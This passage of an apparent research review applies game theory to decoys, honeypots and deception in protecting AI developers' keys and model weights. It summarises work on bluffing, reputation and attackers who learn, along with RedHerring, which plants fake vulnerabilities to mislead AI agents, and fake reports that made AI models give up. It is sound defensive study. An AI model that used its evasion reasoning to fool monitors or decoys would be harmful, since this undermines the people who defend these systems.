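Suppose the price of testing falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because someone has released a better tool. Intruders then use 4 decoys instead of 12, but still use all 6 real keys. The developer gets a third as many alerts, so a manager who saw only the alerts might report that attacks had fallen by two-thirds.

Gans concludes that cheaper verification can reduce alerts without reducing attacks on genuine resources, so alerts are an unreliable measure of exposure. This applies at intermediate costs, when the defender has so many decoys that it needs to keep some in a separate group. At low costs, alerts can fall because attacks fall too. In the example with 60 decoys, alerts drop to zero at a price of 1 because no one uses any keys.

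A developer therefore can't interpret a drop in alerts without other information. It should record how many decoys were in each place and when it moved them, since the drop from 12 to 4 in the example comes entirely from the developer moving 8 decoys. It can also look for use of the real keys from unfamiliar machines or at odd hours. This monitoring produces more false alarms than decoys do, but it measures the loss the developer cares about.

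The example doesn't account for the possibility that the developer replaces all its keys after the first alert, in which case 4 alerts may protect it nearly as well as 12. This is a reason to respond quickly, but it makes the number of alerts even less useful for estimating the number of intruders.

### Does the attacker's ability to test hurt the defender?

Pawlick and Zhu found that an attacker's ability to detect honeypots can help the defender, while Gans found that the mere possibility of testing can hurt the defender. Both are right because they assume different things about what the defender can change.

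In Pawlick and Zhu's game, the share of honeypots is fixed before play begins. The defender who benefits from the attacker's detector has 30 to 40 percent honeypots, too few to deter an attacker without a detector, so almost anything that makes the attacker more hesitant helps. Gans's defender can rearrange its decoys and has already chosen the best arrangement against attackers who can't test them, so a test that changes the attacker's behavior can only hurt the defender.

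Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs lead to the same conclusion if the defender can choose the share of honeypots. Without a detector, the defender's best share is about 41 percent, for a payoff of 0.59. Against a detector that catches 80 percent of honeypots and wrongly flags 50 percent of real systems, the best share rises to about 52 percent and the payoff falls to 0.48, so the detector does hurt this defender, though only slightly.

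The quality of the test also differs. In Pawlick and Zhu's main example, half of the undisguised real systems wrongly show evidence of deception, and these false alarms protect the defender. Gans's results for different checking costs assume a perfect test, which never deters an intruder from using a real key. Pawlick and Zhu's defender also does worse against a perfect detector.

Finally, the two defenders want different things. Catching an attacker is worth 5 to Pawlick and Zhu's defender, and losing a real system costs 10. At the threshold of 40.5 percent honeypots, being attacked gives this defender about −3.9, so it wants the attacker to leave. Gans's central case assumes that detection is valuable enough for the defender to want the intruder to act. In the example with keys, the developer wants intruders to act at a decoy share of 2/3 only if

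⅔ × (value of a catch) > ⅓ × (loss from a real key)

or when a catch is worth more than half as much as a real key costs.

An AI developer will probably be on different sides of this line for different assets. It can cancel a stolen cloud key within minutes of an alert, so losing a key may matter little compared with learning that someone is inside the network, and tempting intruders makes sense. But it can't cancel stolen weights. If losing a frontier model does 100 times as much harm as catching one thief does good, the developer should not encourage anyone to pick from checkpoints that include the real one. It should surround the real checkpoint with so many decoys that searching isn't worthwhile, or keep it somewhere else and leave only fakes within easy reach.

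### Making decoys harder to test

Besides reducing the share of decoys, the developer can respond to a test by making it less accurate, more expensive or more likely to set off an alarm. In the example, the poorer test is worth at most 2 to an intruder. If it costs 2, the intruder gains nothing by buying it, and the developer can go back to two decoys in every three keys.

Many fake keys are easy to recognise. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that keys made from a template can differ from real ones in their opening characters, length, randomness or checksum (extra characters that a program computes from the rest of the key). It instead generates each fake from a statistical model of which characters follow which in real keys of the same kind, and adds noise to the model's counts to protect the real keys it learned from. The text of these fakes is more convincing, but an attacker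 may still be able to tell them from real keys.

Even a fake with flawless text can fail because of what surrounds it. With *m* real keys and *k* decoys, an attacker who picks one at random picks a decoy with probability

*k* / (*m* + *k*)

which is 2/3 for 6 real keys and 12 decoys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* points out that this can collapse if functional clues identify the real key, as deployment scripts can do for checkpoints.

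Attackers can also test decoys using work that others have already done. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* warns that researchers have catalogued the fingerprints of tokens from Thinkst's free hosted service, and suggests that organisations with a lot at stake run the software on their own servers. Looking up a key in a catalogue takes almost no effort and alerts nobody, so it is close to the worst kind of test for the defender.

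The relevant figure is how much an intruder spends to test each key. If an intruder spends 20 units writing a program that recognises one family of decoys, testing takes 2 units per key for ten keys but only 0.2 for a hundred. At 0.2, bait in the example could contain at most 4 percent decoys. Defenders who plant many copies of the same decoy therefore make each one easier to test. AI agents make this worse, since they can write such programs quickly.

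*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a system that plants fake vulnerabilities in source code to waste the effort of AI agents searching for real ones. In each decoy, attacker-controlled input appears to reach a dangerous operation, but the path depends on a condition that can never be true. An agent would give up on a condition that looked too difficult, so RedHerring disguises it as ordinary input processing and copies the names and data structures of the surrounding code. The decoys differ in template, location and parameters, so an agent that has worked out one still has to check the next. An agent that keeps checking uses up its budget, and one that reports the flaw without a working demonstration adds a false positive to its results.

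Checks that set off alarms are less attractive too. Suppose that testing a decoy exposes the intruder with probability *a*, at the same cost of 5 as using it. At a decoy share of 2/3, a perfect test is then worth

10 × ⅓ − 5*a* × ⅔ = 3.33 × (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.4, this comes to 2, so a test priced at 2 is no longer worth buying, and the developer can keep two-thirds of its keys as decoys.

Fake checkpoints are harder to test undetected than fake keys. An intruder can compare a key with a catalogue without contacting the service that would raise the alert, but has to read or copy a checkpoint before running it, which triggers the alarm if the store is monitored. The developer should therefore put the most effort into the details that an intruder can see without opening the file.

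## What if the attacker does not know what kind of defender it faces?

An intruder who doubts that a key is real may be able to test it, but it is harder to find out whether a laboratory runs traps, how good they are, or how far it would go to pursue a thief. Game theorists call private characteristics like these a player's *type*. In a *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, at least one player has a type that the others can't see. Each player starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the others' types, and updates it by Bayes' rule as the game goes on.

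### How many laboratories can bluff?

Take an attacker who gains 8 from a laboratory without traps and loses 4 at one with traps. (These payoffs are invented.) If *p* is the probability that a laboratory has traps, attacking it brings on average

8(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 8 − 12*p*

so the attacker stays away when *p* is above 2/3. If 40 of every 100 laboratories run traps and nobody says anything, an attack is worth 3.2 on average, and all 100 are targets.

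Now the 40 laboratories with traps announce that they have them, because they would rather deter thieves than catch them. A share *f* of the other 60 falsely say the same. The probability that an announcement is true is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*f*)

which stays at or above 2/3 as long as *f* is at most 1/3. Twenty laboratories can therefore bluff successfully. If a twenty-first joins them, attackers do better to ignore the announcements and attack everyone, including the 40 that told the truth.

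A weak defender gains by imitating a strong one when attackers can't tell the two apart and the imitation costs less than the attacks it prevents. Announcing traps costs almost nothing, so all 60 laboratories without them want to do it. Once they do, only 40 percent of announcements are true, and attackers learn nothing from them. Economists call messages that are free and impossible to check *cheap talk*.

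Traps work only if attackers can't see them, so a laboratory needs someone else to confirm that they exist. Police can simply show their patrols. In the model of plain-clothes police by Guo and colleagues, a station can hide a patrol but can't display one that it doesn't have, so anyone who sees two patrols knows that there are at least two.

The auditor doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose all 100 laboratories apply for a certificate, and the auditor passes every one that has traps and mistakenly passes a share *e* of those that don't. The same formula then applies, with *e* in place of *f*. The certificate deters attackers as long as the auditor wrongly passes no more than a third of the laboratories without traps. The certificate should say only that the traps exist and work.

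Spot checks with a penalty have a less obvious effect. Suppose a laboratory without traps loses 10 if it is attacked and faces an expected penalty of 6 if it falsely announces that it has them. All 60 such laboratories would bluff if attackers avoided every announcer, because 6 is less than 10, and none would bluff if attackers ignored the announcements. In equilibrium, 20 laboratories bluff and attackers leave an announcer alone 60 percent of the time. A bluffer then expects to lose 0.4 × 10 + 6 = 10, the same as a laboratory without traps that makes no announcement. Raising the penalty to 8 would not reduce the number of bluffers, but attackers would leave announcers alone 80 percent of the time. Bluffing stops only when the penalty exceeds 10.

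### Relying on a strong defender's reputation

A weak defender can sometimes benefit from an attacker's belief that it is strong, without announcing anything. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) simulates an attack on a chemical plant by an intruder posing as a legitimate user. The defender is "sophisticated" or "primitive", depending on how well it detects attacks, and can monitor commands fully or with fewer resources. Once the intruder thinks the defender is more likely than not to be sophisticated, it attacks less often. A primitive defender can then use the less intensive monitoring and do as well as a sophisticated one. However, this part of the model takes the intruder's belief as given, so the result doesn't explain how a primitive defender could create that belief.

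A sophisticated defender lost up to $55,570 more when the intruder disguised itself than when both sides knew each other's type. When the intruder was also unsure of the defender's type, this extra loss fell to $35,570, a reduction of 36 percent. (Huang and Zhu give the reduction as 64 percent, which is the share of the loss that remained.) The defender would still have done better to learn the intruder's type.

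### When does it pay to misstate the odds?

A laboratory may have real traps but lie about how often it uses them. Nguyen and Xu (2022), in *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?*, studied defenders who can make the protection of each target look somewhat stronger or weaker than it is. If *x* is the real probability of protection, the attacker sees a probability *c* with

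*x* − *α* ≤ *c* ≤ *x* + *β*

where *α* is how much protection the defender can hide and *β* how much it can invent. The result depends on how the attacker treats *c*. A trusting attacker believes it. A cautious attacker knows that it may be false and assumes that every target has as much protection as the limits allow. A strategic attacker works out what the defender has reason to do.

The earlier game with two stores and one trap shows the difference. The developer wants the attacker to choose store B, which holds an older model, over store A, which holds the newest. In every row except the last, the announced probability of a trap at A can differ from the real probability by at most 0.1.

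| Attacker | Announced odds at A | Real odds at A | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, and the developer is known to be honest | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Trusting | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Cautious | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Strategic | 0.77 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Strategic, with no limit on lying | Any | 0.67 | −0.40 |

Exaggerating A's protection lets the developer move the trap more often to B, where the attacker will meet it. A cautious attacker still chooses B, because allowing for an extra 0.1 of protection lowers the value of A by 1.2 and that of B by only 0.6. In Nguyen and Xu's simulated games, most of which had 100 targets, caution did reduce the harm to attackers, but the defender still did much better by deceiving attackers, whether trusting or cautious, than by being honest with them.

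In these simulations, being able to deceive greatly reduced the defender's payoff against strategic attackers. Such attackers ignore the displayed odds because the defender could display the same odds whatever the true ones were. The defender can therefore no longer commit to anything, and it gets the Nash equilibrium payoff, which is −0.40 in the two-store game. An honest defender also does worse, because attackers can't tell that it is honest.

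Nguyen and Xu state this last result for any limits on deception, but it fails in the two-store game when the attacker knows that the error is at most 0.1. If the developer announces 0.77, the attacker then knows that the real odds are at least 0.67, and at those odds B is the better choice. The developer gets −0.01, the same as if it had been honest. An audit that limits only the size of the lie can therefore preserve nearly all the benefit of commitment.

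Their most striking theorem shows that, against trusting attackers, a defender with one guard and a slight ability to hide it can do better than an honest defender with unlimited guards, because visible protection scares attackers away from the place where the defender most wants to catch them. However, the proof relies on an extreme example. For a defender who can hide 0.05 of its protection, the example uses more than 400 targets. At one of them, the defender gains over 60 million points for catching an attacker and loses about 800 if the attack succeeds.

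Only testing can show how trusting real attackers are. The four AI models that almost always gave up after reading Tracebit's fake security report were trusting. But cautious behaviour may not be hard to program. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that a victim can efficiently compute its best worst-case response when the deceiver can misstate the game's payoffs only up to a fixed limit.

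### Building a reputation

A laboratory that expects many attacks has another reason to look tough. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors and can either fight each one with a costly price war or give in. Similarly, a laboratory can respond to a break-in by rebuilding its network and taking the thief to court, or it can quietly fix the vulnerability. A tough laboratory prefers the harsher response even if it faces only one attack, while a soft one doesn't because that response costs more than it recovers.

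If attackers know that the laboratory is soft, the laboratory can't build a reputation for hard responses over a fixed series of attacks. It will respond quietly to the last attack, since there are no later attackers to deter. The second-last attacker knows this, so it expects no hard response to its own attack either, because one would achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier attack, back to the first.

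A little doubt is enough to change this. Kreps and Wilson showed that when *n* attackers remain, the next one stays away if the probability that the laboratory is tough exceeds

*b*ⁿ

where *b* is the probability of a hard response at which a single attack stops paying. With a gain of 8 and a loss of 4, *b* is 2/3.

| Attackers remaining, including this one | Probability of a tough laboratory needed to deter |
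|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |

To see why, suppose that attackers think there is a 40 percent chance that the laboratory is tough. With two attackers left, a soft laboratory responds hard to the first of them one time in three. Anyone who sees a hard response then raises the probability of toughness to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 2/3

which is just enough to make the last attacker hesitate. With four or more left, a soft laboratory would always respond hard, because it has more future attacks to prevent. Attackers expect this and stay away, so the laboratory may never have to pay for the response.

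Unlike the announcement, which a soft laboratory could make without losing anything, this bluff works because a hard response hurts the soft laboratory and a single quiet response reveals that it is soft. The laboratory must also care enough about later attacks. If it doesn't, it gives in the first time, and attackers stay away only if they already thought it more than 67 percent likely to be tough.

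The model also assumes that each attacker sees how the laboratory treated all the earlier ones, but companies seldom publicise break-ins, and an outsider may not be able to tell a hard response from a quiet one. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that a player can't keep up a false reputation of this kind forever when others see its actions only imperfectly. The player can still benefit for a while, as some defenders do in the model by Zhuang and colleagues.

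A persistent attacker is harder to deter than a series of different ones. A criminal who plans only one attack has no reputation to protect. But if the same state agency attacks repeatedly, and the laboratory isn't sure how much punishment the agency will accept, the agency gains by looking tough, just as the laboratory does. Kreps and Wilson found that the two sides then play a game of chicken, in which each keeps fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first.

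### When the defender doesn't know the attacker

The defender has to guess too. It may face thieves who want the newest weights, insiders, extractors who query the API, and hobbyists. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the defender commits to one mixed strategy *x* before it knows which type of attacker will come. If type *θ* has prior probability *p*(*θ*) and responds to *x* with its own best attack *s*, the defender chooses *x* to maximise

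Σ *p*(*θ*) × (the defender's payoff when type *θ* plays *s*)

where the sum runs over all the types.

We now add a hobbyist to the two-store game. The hobbyist prefers the older model in B because it runs on a home computer. The hobbyist gains 8 from B and 2 from A but loses 4 from a trap. The thief's payoffs stay the same. Only two strategies are ever worth considering.

| Chance of a trap at A | Thief chooses | Hobbyist chooses | Developer's payoff from a thief | Developer's payoff from a hobbyist |
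|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A | B | −6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | B | B | 0 | 0 |

If a share *q* of attackers are thieves, the developer's average payoff is 1 − 7*q* if it traps A one-third of the time and 0 if it traps A two-thirds of the time. The developer should therefore concentrate on catching hobbyists if fewer than one attacker in seven is a thief, and on protecting A otherwise.

An insider who knows where the trap is will go to the other store, however often the developer traps each one. If the developer traps A two-thirds of the time, it loses 4 on average to such an insider. Once more than a quarter of attackers are such insiders, the developer does better by always trapping A, because insiders can then reach only the older model. Extractors never enter either store, so they don't affect how often to trap A, but they are a reason to spend some of the budget on the API instead.

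Each additional attacker type makes the defender's best strategy harder to find. With one type, a computer solves one linear program per target. With four types and 100 targets, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations of responses. Practical methods avoid checking each combination by solving a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables represent the attackers' choices.

### Honeypots that move as the defender learns

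Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, used such a program to place honeypots against several attackers at once. Their network consists of machines joined by links, and an attacker needs a suitable exploit to cross each link. Attackers differ in their targets and in their skill, which determines the exploits they have. They take the cheapest route to their target. The value of protecting a machine falls with its distance from the targets. At the standard setting, each step multiplies it by 0.4, so a machine two steps from a target worth 20 is worth

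0.4² × 20 = 3.2

and a honeypot costs 3.

The defender starts by treating all the types as equally likely. After each round it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, solves the game again and moves the honeypots. An attacker who uses an exploit that low-skilled attackers don't have can't be one of them, so their probability drops to zero. Observing cheap exploits is less informative, because skilled attackers use those too when they can. (An attacker may also imitate another type on purpose, the subject of *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019).)

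Park and Dagher tested seven pairs of attackers on a network of 15 machines. No attacker succeeded after the second round, and the defence stopped low-skilled ones almost immediately. But in all five pairs that included a highly skilled attacker, that attacker reached its target in the first round. That might be acceptable for a service that can recover after each attack, but a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, so a defence that learns from the first theft comes too late.

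The starting probabilities matter most in the first round. On networks of 100 machines, Park and Dagher compared their method with placing honeypots at random or on the most valuable machines. With only one honeypot, their method sometimes did worse than both at first, which they attribute to the equal starting probabilities. It usually overtook them in later rounds as it learned. All the attackers in these larger tests were highly skilled, so the tests don't measure how well the method tells skill levels apart. The attackers also kept the same goals throughout, which makes them easier to predict than real ones. The method took only about a second to run on networks of 500 machines.

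### What if the two sides start from different beliefs?

Most of these models assume that both sides share a prior. In Guo and colleagues' model, the attacker never sees how often the police hide a patrol, but works it out because both sides know how common each type of police station is and expect the same equilibrium. Nobody has published a count of AI laboratories that run traps, so attackers have no obvious way to work out how common such laboratories are.

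The announcement example is very sensitive to this. In a variant of the example, the real share of laboratories with traps stays at 40 percent, and attackers count the announcements and compare them with the share of laboratories they believe have traps.

| Share that attackers think run traps | Announcements that still deter, as a share of all laboratories | Laboratories without traps that can bluff |
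|---|---|---|
| 20% | Up to 30% | None |
| 40% | Up to 60% | One-third |
| 60% | Up to 90% | Five-sixths |

In the first row, announcements fail even if everyone is honest. Attackers who expect 20 traps and hear 40 announcements conclude that half the announcements are false, and a 1/2 chance of a real trap is too low to deter them. An audit would also help here, because attackers could then judge a certificate by the auditor's record instead of their guess about the industry.

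Reputation depends less on the attacker's starting belief. An attacker who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the laboratory is tough stays away when three or more attackers remain, while one who thinks the chance is only 5 percent stays away when eight or more remain. But the belief can't be zero, and Kreps and Wilson warn that small changes in players' initial beliefs can greatly alter the outcome. They write that "nothing in the theory of games will help one" choose those beliefs.

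Defenders can get their own priors wrong too. Public decoys attract mostly amateurs, so a developer that relied on honeypot logs might estimate that 10 percent of its attackers are thieves when the true figure for its own network is 30 percent. In the two-store game, it would then trap A only one-third of the time, for an average payoff of 1 − 7 × 0.3 = −1.1 instead of the 0 it could have had. The opposite mistake, assuming 30 percent when the true figure is 10, lowers its payoff by only 0.3. A developer that is unsure should therefore assume that serious thieves are more common than they are in its logs.

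## What changes when the attacker learns over time?

An attacker can learn a developer's odds without being told, by watching where the traps are or trying repeatedly. In the two-store game, the developer benefits when the attacker learns the odds correctly. If the developer traps store A 70 percent of the time, an attacker who knows this goes for the older model in B, and the developer gets −0.1 on average. An attacker who thinks A is trapped less than 2/3 of the time goes for the newest model in A, and the developer gets −1.6 on average.

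Suppose that an attacker finds out where the trap was on 100 separate draws and uses the share at A as an estimate of *x*. The estimate typically misses by about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

which is more than the 0.033 between 0.70 and 2/3. About 22 percent of such attackers wrongly conclude that A is the better target. After 1,000 draws the typical error is only 0.014, and about 1 percent make this mistake.

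| Draws the attacker has seen | Choose A when *x* = 0.70 | Developer's payoff | Choose A when *x* = 0.74 | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | −0.63 | 25% | −0.44 |
| 100 | 22% | −0.43 | 5% | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.12 | Almost none | −0.22 |

Against attackers who have seen 100 draws, a developer at 0.70 does slightly worse than the −0.40 it would get without commitment. It needs a wider margin, such as 0.74, until attackers know more. Publishing audited odds would solve the problem faster, because attackers would no longer have to estimate them.

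How quickly attackers learn depends on how often the developer draws a new location. Collecting 1,000 observations takes 19 years if draws are weekly and six weeks if they are hourly. An API that alters suspicious answers at random makes a new draw for every request, so an attacker who sends 160 requests an hour and can recognise altered answers could learn the odds in about six hours. Frequent draws help the developer in the two-store game, and a leaked location soon goes out of date.

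In this game, a developer should move the trap often but rarely change its odds, because changing the odds is riskier. Suppose the developer alternates between months at *x* = 0.9 and months at *x* = 0.5. Attackers who look only at the long-run average see 0.7 and choose B, so the developer gets −0.1, the same as if it had stayed at 0.7. Attackers who notice which kind of month it is choose A whenever *x* is 0.5, and the developer's average falls to −2.35.

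### Attackers who learn from their own results

Most attackers can't see where a trap was, but they do find out how their own attempts went. Game theorists often describe such attackers by their *regret*, which after a series of attacks is

(payoff from the best single target in hindsight) − (payoff the attacker actually got)

If the trap was at A in 70 weeks out of 100, attacking B every week would have earned 70 × 2 − 30 × 4 = 20, and attacking A every week would have earned −40. An attacker who earned 5 has a regret of 15. A learning rule is *no-regret* if the average regret per attack shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the defender does. One simple no-regret rule gives each target a weight, raises the weight when attacking that target would have earned a lot, and chooses each target with probability proportional to its weight.

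*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can secure nearly the Stackelberg value per round in the long run, whichever no-regret rule the attacker uses. This value is the defender's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is 0 in the two-store game. The result holds even if the attacker sees only the outcome of its own choices, but it requires that none of the attacker's options is always matched or beaten by some mixture of the others.

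The defender does this by keeping a margin. At *x* = 0.70, B is worth 0.6 more to the attacker than A, so each attack on A adds 0.6 to the attacker's regret on average. If the regret after 1,000 attacks is 60, the attacker can have chosen A only about 100 times. At *x* = 0.67 the difference is 0.06, and the attacker could choose A every time with the same regret. As the number of attacks grows, the attacker's regret per attack shrinks, so the defender can safely narrow the margin.

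These guarantees apply to averages over many rounds. They suit an API, where jailbreakers and distillers make thousands of attempts and the provider can recover from most of them. They help little in protecting weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

### Taking advantage of the attacker's memory

A defender can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value by letting the attacker form a habit and then changing strategy. Deng and colleagues showed that this is impossible if the attacker has only two options, as in the two-store game, or if the game is zero-sum. With three options, the strategy can work against *mean-based* learners, who nearly always choose the option with the highest total payoff so far. The payoffs below come from their example, with 0.1 in place of a very small number.

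| Defender's choice | Attacker plays Left | Attacker plays Middle | Attacker plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Defender 0, attacker 0.1 | Defender −2, attacker −1 | Defender −2, attacker 0 |
| Bottom | Defender 0, attacker −1 | Defender −2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but the defender can do better by playing Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. During the first half, the attacker settles on Left and builds up a total of 50, while Middle would have lost 500. After the switch, Left's total falls to 0 in 50 rounds. Middle now has the highest payoff per round, but its total is still so low that the attacker plays Right for the last 450 rounds. The defender gets 2 in each of those rounds, for an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

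The attacker ends with a total of 0, the same as if it had always played Middle or always played Right. By the usual definition, it has no regret. Under a stricter measure, *swap regret*, an attacker has regret if it would have done better by replacing every instance of one choice with another. This attacker would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that if an attacker's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the defender can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

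So whether changing strategy helps the defender depends on how the attacker weighs past rounds. If the attacker in this example had given recent rounds more weight, it would soon have learned to choose Middle, and the defender would have got −2 each time.

### Attackers who make good forecasts

*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies attackers who, before each round, predict how likely the defender is to make each choice and then choose the best response to that prediction. The only requirement is that the predictions are *calibrated*. In the two-store game, the attacker's forecasts lead it to choose B in some weeks. If those forecasts put the trap at A with an average probability of 75 percent, the trap must have been at A in about 75 percent of those weeks.

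In the long run, the best average payoff a defender can get against such an attacker is the Stackelberg value. The two-store game shows why the defender can't get more. The attacker chooses B only when it forecasts an *x* of at least 2/3, so the true average in those weeks must be about 2/3 or higher, and the developer gets at most 0. In the weeks when the attacker chooses A, the true average is at most 2/3 and the developer gets at most −2. No pattern of changes can beat this, because a pattern that fooled the attacker would make its forecasts uncalibrated.

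More surprisingly, the defender can reach the Stackelberg value without knowing the attacker's payoffs at the start. It tries different odds, keeps each one long enough for the attacker's forecasts to catch up, and records which target the attacker chooses. It then commits to the best odds it has found, with a safety margin for errors in the attacker's forecasts. The defender learns faster if the attacker's forecasts adapt quickly. But the guarantee is very slow, because part of the error shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/14), where *T* is the number of rounds. Halving that part takes about 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times as many rounds. (This is a worst case, and real progress could be much faster.)

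*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that the defender can't count on getting the Stackelberg value if it knows only that the attacker has no regret. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the attacker's payoffs. Whatever method the defender uses to tell them apart, some no-regret attacker can behave so that the defender falls short of the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The attacker can hide its preferences because a no-regret rule allows some bad choices, as long as they become rare. A calibrated attacker, by contrast, always chooses its best response to its own forecast, so its choices reveal its preferences.

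Zhang and colleagues also found conditions under which the defender's learning works again, such as when the defender knows the attacker's update rule and the size of each update. A company could know this about an attacking program it has captured and studied, but it is unlikely to know it about a foreign agency.

The guarantee also weakens when several attackers learn at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the defender gets less than the Stackelberg value. The defender can still secure a different benchmark, in which the attackers coordinate their responses to its commitment.

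### Lying in the first round

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may choose a worse target now to get a better one later. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether it faces the thief, who prefers the newest model in A, or the hobbyist, who prefers the older one in B. It starts by trapping each store half the time. If the first attack is on A, it concludes that the attacker is the thief and sets *x* to 2/3. If the first attack is on B, it concludes that the attacker is the hobbyist and sets *x* to 1/3.

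An honest thief attacks A and gains 2 on average, then faces odds at which attacking either store gains nothing on average. A thief who lies by attacking B first loses 1, but the developer then guards A less, and the second attack gains 4. Lying therefore raises the thief's total from 2 to 3 and lowers the developer's from −4 to −5.5. The hobbyist has the same reason to lie by attacking A first, so the developer can't solve the problem by distrusting only attacks on B.

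*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes how often attackers should lie when the defender knows that they might. The games had two or three rounds and random payoffs, and both sides moved at the same time. Attackers lied most when the defender was quite unsure of their type, since a defender who is almost certain is hard to mislead. They also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had enough guards for nearly all of them. Adding a third round made lying in the first somewhat more common, because the attacker had longer to profit from it.

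A defender who took every attack at face value lost heavily to attackers who lied, but one who allowed for lying avoided most of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that when attackers see the odds before they act, some small games have an equilibrium without lying. These games have two targets, two types and one guard, like the one with the thief and the hobbyist. The thief's lie therefore depends on the developer's simple rule for interpreting the first attack.

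Planning for lies takes a lot of computation. Finding the equilibrium took more than 24 minutes with three rounds and only five targets, and the time grew quickly with each extra target. A company with hundreds of servers would need a simpler method.

### Pretending to be another type for good

The thief's lie lasts one round, and then an attack on A exposes it. A more patient attacker can imitate another type permanently. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) asked which type an attacker should imitate if the defender will learn its apparent payoffs and then choose the best odds against those payoffs. They ignore losses during the learning period, assuming it is short compared with the period that follows.

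The best lie usually makes the game look zero-sum. In the two-store game, the thief would act as if its payoffs were the exact opposites of the developer's, which means acting as if it cared much more about A than it does. The developer would then learn to set *x* to 0.8 instead of 2/3. With A so heavily guarded, the thief goes for B and gains

6 × 0.8 − 4 = 0.8

instead of the 0 it would get by being truthful. The developer's payoff falls from 0 to −0.4. The thief never has to act out of character, because someone with the imitated payoffs would be just as willing to attack B at these odds.

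A developer could have worked out *x* = 0.8 without observing any attacks, because finding it takes only the developer's own payoffs. It is the *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. Gan and colleagues proved that in security games of this kind, one of the attacker's best lies is always one that leads the defender to its maximin strategy. The defender then gains nothing from learning.

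Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extended the analysis to Stackelberg games in general. The attacker can always find the best fake payoffs, or nearly the best, in a reasonable computing time. It can also choose them so that the defender has only one best strategy to learn, so the lie doesn't depend on how anyone breaks ties. No lie can push the defender below its maximin payoff, which it could guarantee without learning anything. The attacker also needs to know the defender's payoffs to find the best lie. A developer therefore has a reason not to publish exactly how bad it would be to lose each model.

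### Committing to a response for every type

The lie works because the defender always chooses the best strategy against the attacker type it has learned. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that gives its strategy for each type it might learn.

Suppose the developer announces that if the attacker looks zero-sum, it will set *x* to 0.79 instead of 0.8. An attacker with those payoffs would then strictly prefer A, so a thief who wants to keep up the pretence has to attack A too. At these odds, that brings the thief

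8 − 12 × 0.79 = −1.48

on average, so this lie no longer pays. If the attacker really is zero-sum, the developer loses an extra 0.12. (A smaller shift would cost less.) The thief could still imitate some type in between, so a useful policy has to cover every type the attacker might plausibly claim to be.

Gan and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best policy when the list of attacker types is finite. They score a policy by comparing the defender's payoff with what it would have got from a truthful attacker, and take the worst case over all types. For an unlimited or unknown list, they suggest making the outcome less predictable. When several targets would be equally good for the learned type, the defender steers the attacker to one of them at random, favouring those that are better for the defender. This makes no difference to a truthful attacker, but a lying attacker may not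 get the target it lied to reach.

In the simulations, a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little when the possible attacker types were all random. The defender lost much more when they included the zero-sum type, because the other types then had reason to imitate it. With the best policy, the defender sometimes did nearly as well as against truthful attackers. An AI developer that faces a rival state should probably expect the harder case, because their conflict is close to zero-sum.

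A policy can also beat the Bayesian Stackelberg approach of using one strategy against all types. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* gives an example with a ranger, two wildlife areas and two equally likely types of poacher. The best single strategy gets the ranger 0 on average, while a policy with a different strategy for each type gets about 0.25. The ranger accepts a slightly worse result against one type so that the other gains nothing by imitating it. In general Stackelberg games, however, it is computationally hard to find the best policy or even approximate it.

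The policy has to be credible, like announced odds. A developer that said 0.79 and then played 0.8 would make lying worthwhile again.

### Can attackers mislead a system that retrains on their traffic?

Defenders who learn from honeypots face a similar problem. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) models a defender who wants to know which features of a machine attract attackers, such as its operating system or open ports. The defender varies these features across a network of honeypots, records which machines attackers choose, and uses the results to make real machines look less attractive and decoys more so.

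Shi and colleagues proved that this still works if attackers falsify a small enough share of the data. Their condition is that the share is at most

*ερ* / (4*αm*)

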